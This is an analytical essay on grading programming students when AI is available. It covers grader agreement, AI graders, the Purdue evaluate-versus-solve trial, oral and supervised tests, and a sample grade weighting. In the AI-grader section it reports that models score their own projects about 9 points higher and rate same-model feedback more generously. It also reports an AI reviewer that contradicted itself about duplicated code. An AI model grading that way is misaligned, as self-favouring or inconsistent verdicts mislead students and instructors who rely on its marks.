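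Experienced instructors can also disagree, particularly about what deserves credit. Messer and colleagues cite a study in which 30 instructors graded two solutions to a calculus problem that contrasted good reasoning with a correct answer. Twelve gave one solution the higher mark, 13 favoured the other and five marked them equally. In another study they cite, a course leader and undergraduate assistants agreed on 49.4% of their marks for engineering students' programs.

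Simpler scales and smaller tasks seem to help graders agree. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, two researchers scored short student programs as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion and reached a kappa of 0.87. But their criteria included correctness and compiler warnings, which are easier to agree on than readability. Explanations are harder to grade. For *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), pairs of researchers used a five-point scale to grade written explanations of what a piece of code does. Their kappa was only 0.57, even though they had first graded a shared sample and discussed their differences.

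There is less evidence on how consistently students mark each other. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* cites a review of peer code review that lists reliability and reviewers' limited expertise among its recurring difficulties. One instructor at the workshop capped peer marks at 40% of an assignment's grade.

Graders who share a course should practise together before marking. In a study by Chen, Haldar and colleagues, three graders scored 20 pieces of feedback separately, met to settle disagreements and clarify the rubric, and did this three times. Their agreement on the remaining feedback was still only moderate, with kappas mostly above 0.4. A single mark isn't dependable even after practice, so it is safer to grade several short reviews per student than one long one. The instructor can also repeat a few reviews later in the pile to check whether graders have become stricter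 or more lenient.

### AI graders

AI graders agree most closely with human graders when each decision is small and self-contained. Heiner and colleagues at Surge AI compared three current models with a software engineer on 293 verdicts about whether an agent's work met a specific criterion. The models agreed with the engineer 85% to 86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. These percentages include chance agreement. When all the models agreed, the engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the figures.

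*SWE Atlas* (2026), another test of coding agents, reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.88 for humans and AI graders on similarly narrow criteria. Neither result comes from students' work.

*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared an AI model's ratings with two researchers' ratings on 100 code review comments, which are closer to a student's review. Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity.

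AI graders do worse with whole projects and broad rubrics. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (2026) found no significant correlation between AI and human marks for programming assignments (r = −0.18). The average mark was 60 from the AI and 81 from humans. In *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), an AI grader and a teaching assistant disagreed about what counted as a "major mechanic", much as human graders disagreed about "some" and "majority".

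Newer models still mark differently from teaching assistants. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared marks from seven current models with teaching assistants' marks on 56 student projects. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, and the models' marks were on average 6 to 48 points lower out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, but its marks were on average 41 points lower than the assistants'. An instructor could correct for that gap by adding points to every mark.

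Missed faults are harder to correct for. Alexander planted errors in copies of a good project to see whether the models would lower its mark. The original averaged 95%. A copy whose main finding was wrong averaged 92%, as did one with tests that checked nothing. Only invented data lowered the mark much, because the rubric gave it an automatic zero. Even then, one of the seven models gave that copy 100%. An AI grader that barely lowers the mark for a false main finding might also give high marks to a student's review that missed the error.

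Models also tend to rate their own work more highly. Alexander found that they scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did. In Chen, Haldar and colleagues' study, the AI grader rated feedback that OpenAI's o1 wrote on students' explanations more highly than the human experts did. A student who writes a review with the same model as the grader might therefore get a higher mark than one who writes it alone.

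High agreement with humans would not prove that an AI grader is right, because both could share a bias, such as a preference for long comments whether or not they help. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, 2026), people and AI models sorted teachers' messages into categories. The AI models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. Yet an expert who did not know which version was which preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the AI one 48.5%, which is not a significant difference. In some categories, the people shared a bias that the expert rejected.

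For the rubric above, software can check the failing input and run the tests on the repaired program. A person should mark consequence and priority, which depend most on what the program is for. An AI grader could mark the same reviews separately, and the person could then recheck those where their marks differ widely.

### AI-assisted code review in a Melbourne course

AI can also write reviews for students to respond to. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a master's project course at the University of Melbourne in 2023 and 2024. When students proposed a change to their team's program, an OpenAI model could comment on it using a checklist that included names, duplicated code and logic. The model offered criticism but no finished code. Part of the students' mark depended on the quality of their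 code reviews and reflections.

Students made further changes after 32% of the AI's reviews in 2023 and 33% in 2024. This is weak evidence that the reviews prompted the changes, because teams often keep changing their code anyway and the study had no comparison with code changes that the AI did not review. The share of teams using the tool fell from 93% to 50%.

Of the 16 students who completed a voluntary survey, 80% agreed that the tool had improved their coding skills and prepared them for future reviews. But the researchers did not test whether students had become better at reviewing or writing code. The longer written reflections were also mostly positive, but they counted for 8% of the grade, which may have discouraged blunt criticism. One student reported that the AI told them to remove duplicated code but said there was none when asked where it was, so its review would get no marks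 for location.

High approval does not always mean more learning, even in a larger, randomised trial. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe such a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, in which 248 programming students received either ordinary error messages or the same messages with AI feedback. Of those who received the AI feedback, 81% rated it very or extremely useful. On a later test without it, they worked faster than the other group, but their scores were not significantly different.

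## Deciding how much of the grade should rest on judging code

Instructors who can set review tasks and mark them fairly must still decide how much of the grade those tasks should carry. Becker and colleagues wanted assessment to move towards comparing and judging solutions, but courses can differ in how far they move.

### Why judging might count for more

One reason to give judging code more weight is that teachers can no longer tell much about a student from a working program written at home. Ben and Dev both handed in Rainfall programs that they didn't understand. Qiao and colleagues found that their students built more with Copilot but didn't understand more, and they recommend assessing correctness and comprehension separately. *CS 1.5* (2026), a report on a course that combines introductory programming with discrete mathematics, describes a wider shift away from treating code written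 from scratch as the main evidence of learning.

But this is an argument against relying on any unsupervised work, because a chatbot can write a take-home code review as easily as a program.

The other reason is that programmers increasingly check code they did not write. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* notes that most developers now use AI tools and have to review, test and debug their output. If graduates will spend much of their time doing this, a course should probably teach it, and students tend to take a skill more seriously when it is graded.

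Instructors have begun to change their assessments, but not always towards judging code. Terroso and Pinto surveyed 31 instructors in Portugal for *The Influence of GenAI on the Evaluation of Computer Programming Students* and found that 68% had changed how they assess students. Those who had changed the most tended to use oral or written tests, set more complex projects and ban AI during assessment. Respondents' main worry, shared by 84%, was that students would lack fundamental skills. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited part of it through personal contacts.

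### What Bloom's taxonomy implies

Becker and colleagues also argued that evaluating code quality engages students "at the highest level of Bloom's taxonomy", a widely used classification of what teachers want students to learn, ordered from simple to complex. Krathwohl, who helped write both the 1956 original and the 2001 revision, describes them in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*.

| | Original (1956) | Revision (2001) |
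|---|---|---|
| Highest | Evaluation | Create |
| | Synthesis | Evaluate |
| | Analysis | Analyse |
| | Application | Apply |
| | Comprehension | Understand |
| Lowest | Knowledge | Remember |

Evaluation is the highest level only in the original version of Bloom's taxonomy. The revision renamed synthesis "create" and moved it to the top, so designing a new program now ranks above criticising one.

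Neither version supports replacing writing code with judging it. Under the original's assumption that students must master each level before the next, they would learn to put programs together before evaluating them. The revision relaxes this rule by letting the levels overlap, but it places creating above evaluating.

The level also depends on the task. A student who writes their tenth loop to sum a list is mostly applying a familiar procedure, and one who remarks that `r` is a bad variable name is doing only simple evaluation. Instructors can use the taxonomy to notice that a course never asks students to evaluate anything, but not to decide how many marks evaluation deserves.

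### Whether students must write before they can judge

Computing educators disagree about how much judging code should count. At the online workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe, some participants thought reading code might become more important than writing it. Others thought students couldn't criticise code properly without knowing how to program, just as a music critic needs to know some theory. One suggestion was to give beginners a critiquing exercise that is too hard for them, so that failing motivates them to learn the fundamentals.

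Research on debugging gives some support to the music-critic view. *Debugging* describes interviews and tests with 21 students in a second programming course at seven colleges and universities. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some good programmers were poor debuggers. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) report the same pattern from earlier research. They also cite a list of what debugging can require, including knowledge of the language, the program's actual and intended behaviour, common bugs and ways to find them. Someone who writes programs will pick up much of this, but perhaps not the techniques for finding bugs.

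This suggests that writing code helps students judge it but does not replace practice at judging. It doesn't prove that writing has to come first, because good students may be good at both.

Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to find the order directly. They analysed four exams from an introductory Python course with 677 students. The exams tested writing code, tracing it (working out its output) and explaining in plain English what it does, among other skills. For each pair of skills, they calculated a measure called conviction:

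conviction(A ⇒ B) = P(A) × P(not B) / P(A and not B)

P(A) is the share of students who do well on skill A. A high value means that few students do well on A without also doing well on B, so B may be a prerequisite for A. Suppose that 50 of 100 students explain code well, 65 write it well and 45 do both. Then 5 students can explain but not write, and 20 can write but not explain:

conviction(explain ⇒ write) = 0.50 × 0.35 / 0.05 = 3.5

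conviction(write ⇒ explain) = 0.65 × 0.50 / 0.20 ≈ 1.6

The first value is higher, so writing looks like a prerequisite for explaining.

In the real data, tracing came before writing. Writing came before explaining when "doing well" meant scoring above the mean, but the two had no clear order when it meant scoring above the median.

The method has a weakness that may explain why the result depends on the cut-off. If two skills are positively related, the higher conviction always points to the skill that more students did well on as the prerequisite. An easy writing question and a hard explaining question would therefore make writing look like the prerequisite, whatever the true order. The exams also did not test whether students could find faults or compare the quality of programs, so they give only indirect evidence about judging code.

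Practice in one skill can also improve another. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites research in which tracing exercises improved students' code writing, even among students who already traced well. A course can therefore introduce short code reviews in the first weeks, while students are still learning to write code, and give most of the marks to writing code.

### When AI writes the review, or replaces it

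Students have good reasons to let AI do their reviewing. In Oliveira and colleagues' survey at Melbourne, 87% of respondents found AI-assisted review more productive than working through a checklist by hand. Workshop participants did not think they could reliably tell who had written a critique. They suggested moving critique into settings where AI is absent or of little use, such as supervised tests, debates and whiteboard exams.

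That would deal with cheating, but perhaps AI will soon do most code review at work too. One participant had designed a course on reading code because she expected graduates to read far more code than they write. Six months later, she no longer believed they would need to know how to read it. She had just spent a week having one model write code, a second review it and the first make the corrections, and no person had read any of it.

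Other participants gave three reasons why people should still understand code. AI tools might become unavailable. They might also become expensive, and people who understand code could use them more efficiently. The third and strongest reason is that code is precise where English is ambiguous. For example, someone who can't read a Rainfall program needs another way to find out what it does when there are no valid readings.

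A week of work without human review shows that people can already work this way, but not that the code was good. Still, forecasts of what programmers will do in ten years are a weak basis for dividing up marks. Grading students on how well they judge code is easier to defend if they already need that skill elsewhere in the course, for instance to check AI-written help with their exercises.

### The Purdue trial

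The most direct comparison of evaluating and solving comes from Purdue University. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* describes a randomised trial in a third-year algorithms course in spring 2025. The analysis covered the 220 of 227 enrolled students who completed the course for credit.

Each of the six homework assignments had four exercises. Everyone solved the same three exercises, which were worth 30 points each. The fourth was harder and worth 10 points. Some students designed an algorithm for it, proved it correct and analysed its running time. The others pasted the same problem into a new ChatGPT conversation, using GPT-4o, and graded the answer. They had to identify any errors and explain whether each was minor or major, but did not have to correct them.

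Students named the people they usually worked with, in groups of up to six, and the researchers randomly assigned each whole group to Group A or Group B. Group A evaluated AI answers in the first three assignments and solved the problems in the last three. Group B did the opposite. The midterm came after the third assignment, before the groups switched.

In one exercise, each part of an amusement park ride was a sequence of climbs and drops. Students had to find the longest ride that starts and ends on the ground and never goes below it. A correct solution sorts the parts and then fills in a two-dimensional table of partial results. GPT-4o didn't sort the parts and often used a one-dimensional table. A midterm question about choosing trading strategies required similar reasoning, so the researchers could test whether students had learned the idea. The final also had a matched question.

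The table gives average marks. Bold figures belong to the group that had evaluated AI answers on the relevant material.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth exercise, assignments 1–3 (of 10) | **5.97** | 5.85 |
| Fourth exercise, assignments 4–6 (of 10) | 4.15 | **6.72** |
| Whole midterm (of 101) | **60.7** | 61.8 |
| Matched midterm question (of 15) | **1.62** | 1.95 |
| Whole final (of 113) | 58.2 | 59.1 |
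| Matched final question (of 15) | 5.79 | **5.43** |

Students who evaluated AI answers got much higher homework marks in the second half of the course, but no difference in exam results was statistically significant. In a survey after the final, the median student was neutral about whether evaluating had helped more than solving, and 77% said the changed exercises had not affected how they studied.

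### What the trial can tell an instructor

The homework marks are weak evidence of learning, because the two tasks had different marking criteria. Finding an error in someone else's algorithm may also be easier than inventing an algorithm.

The published significance test for these marks (p = 0.035) is also hard to interpret because it compares one group's advantage with the other's. Group A scored 18 percentage points higher when evaluating than when solving, and group B scored 9 points higher, but the two could differ just because the later topics were harder. The average advantage of 13.5 points is a better measure of the effect on marks. If students' marks are independent, this average is about eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

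The exam results are more relevant, but the change to the course was small. It affected one exercise in four and 10 of the 100 points on each assignment, and students still wrote complete solutions to the other three problems. The trial can't show what would happen if evaluation replaced half or most of the writing.

By the final, both groups had spent half the course evaluating AI answers and half solving problems, so their total scores can't separate the effects of the two tasks. Scores by topic allow a better comparison. On problems from the second half of the course, group B, which had evaluated AI answers on those topics, averaged 46.4% and group A averaged 45.9%. On problems from the first half, when group A had done the evaluating, group A averaged 71.4% and group B averaged 73.2%. Neither difference was significant.

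The matched midterm question shows little about which kind of practice was better, because it was so hard that at least half the students in each group scored zero. The researchers call this result inconclusive and rely on the matched question in the final.

A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the two activities are equally good. On the midterm, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of evaluating runs from 4.8 points lower to 2.6 points higher. If an instructor had decided beforehand that a loss of more than 3 points would be unacceptable, the trial could not have ruled it out.

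The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers randomised working groups but analysed students as individuals, and students who work together are likely to have similar marks. The researchers point out that accounting for this would make the finding of no significant difference more secure. It would also widen the confidence interval, leaving more room for a real benefit or harm.

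It's also unclear how the results apply to current models or to beginners. The instructors chose problems that GPT-4o got wrong. A stronger model might solve some of them, and students would then sometimes have to recognise a correct answer. The students in the study were third-years who already knew how to program, and they judged algorithms and proofs rather than code they could run.

The trial gives reasonable support for adding a small amount of code evaluation to a course like Purdue's, but not for cutting back heavily on writing code in a first programming course.

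### Four ways to verify what students can do

However the grade is split between writing and judging code, most of the marks should come from work that students demonstrably did themselves. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What it verifies | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctored review | The student can find and explain faults without AI | A supervised room and a checked set of programs | Whether the student can write a program |
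| Oral questioning | The student understands a program and can discuss changes to it | Often 10 to 20 minutes per student, plus examiner training | Whether the student could have written it, and how much nerves or language affected the answers |
| Process records | How the student says the work developed | Time to read drafts, chat logs and reflections | Whether the record is genuine |
| Closed-book coding | The student can write a short program alone | A supervised room, and slow marking if the exam is on paper | Whether the student can design a larger program or judge other people's code |

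The workshop, which a working group of SIGCSE (an association of computing educators) held in July 2026, offers many examples of these methods in use. But participants spent the two hours describing their own courses and opinions, and nobody measured results. People who saw no need to change their assessments probably did not sign up.

Participants generally favoured combining closed-book exams with work that allows AI, and the formats they suggested included in-class debugging exercises. If students must judge code without AI in the exam, it seems fair to let them practise without it too.

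When questioning students orally, one instructor found that those who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code. Those who hadn't could spend the full ten minutes searching for the answer to the first question. Another instructor allowed each student twenty minutes to design one algorithm and prove it correct.

These methods take a lot of staff time in a large class. One course held code reviews for 200 students by dividing them among 10 to 15 teaching assistants, who first practised together. Another instructor calls only some students each week, without announcing whose turn it is.

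Students can also prepare for an oral exam by studying AI-written code, and may then explain it well but still be unable to write anything similar. Participants therefore recommended asking students to extend the program on the spot, or at least to say how they would meet a new requirement. Oral exams can disadvantage students with communication difficulties or limited English, and workshop participants did not find a full solution.

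Many instructors collect chat logs or accounts of how the code developed, but participants in the discussion on fairness said they did not grade these records. Students leave out some uses of AI, disagree about what counts as use, or report that they used none to avoid writing the details. AI can also generate a plausible record of work that never happened.

Asking for a video instead of text doesn't fully solve this, because students can use AI to write the script, as one instructor found. Process records are probably more useful for deciding what to ask in an oral check than for awarding marks.

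**Closed-book coding** tests can reveal gaps in learning that good projects hide. In a systems programming course with 700 students, an instructor introduced an open-ended project and then saw more students fail the in-person tests. She thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning". Other things may have changed, but without supervised tests she might not have noticed the problem. Another instructor has students type their answers on laptops under supervision to avoid marking handwritten code.

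### A sample weighting

The following example weighting is for an imaginary introductory course with 400 students. The exact percentages are a matter of judgement.

| Component | Supervised? | Mainly assesses | Share of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly programming exercises | No | Writing | 10% |
| Take-home reviews | No | Judging | 5% |
| Two programming tests in the lab | Yes | Writing | 30% |
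| One review test in the lab | Yes | Judging | 15% |
| Oral check in which students change their own program | Yes | Writing | 10% |
| Final exam, writing short programs | Yes | Writing | 20% |
| Final exam, finding faults and comparing programs | Yes | Judging | 10% |

Writing code accounts for 70% of the grade and judging code for 30%. Beginners need to learn to write programs, and there is little evidence that judging code can replace practice in writing it. Graders tend to disagree about code quality, so most of the marks for judging should depend on verdicts and failing inputs that software can check.

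Students do 85% of the graded work under supervision, compared with nearly 64% at Tartu. A student who gives all the take-home work to a chatbot can gain at most 15 marks from it. The take-home work still carries marks because many students won't practise otherwise. Two workshop participants guessed that only about one student in ten is fully self-motivated.

At ten minutes per student, the oral check takes

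400 × 10 = 4,000 minutes

or about 67 hours. If the course calls 40 students a week for ten weeks, four tutors each spend 100 minutes a week on it, not counting preparation and breaks. A course without enough tutors could drop the oral check and give its 10% to the lab tests.

The weighting matters most for students who are much better at one skill than the other. Suppose a student gets full marks for take-home work, 80% on supervised judging and only 20% on supervised writing. Supervised writing is worth 60 marks and supervised judging 25, so the total is

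15 + (0.2 × 60) + (0.8 × 25) = 47

If the pass mark is 50, the student fails. If the course swapped the two supervised shares, the total would be

15 + (0.2 × 25) + (0.8 × 60) = 68

and the student would pass despite being barely able to write a program alone.

Under the original weighting, a student who gets 80% on supervised writing and 20% on supervised judging also scores 68, and passes despite being weak at finding faults. If the next course depends on both skills, the instructor can require a minimum mark in each, such as 40%, and allow students who fall short in one part to retake only that part.
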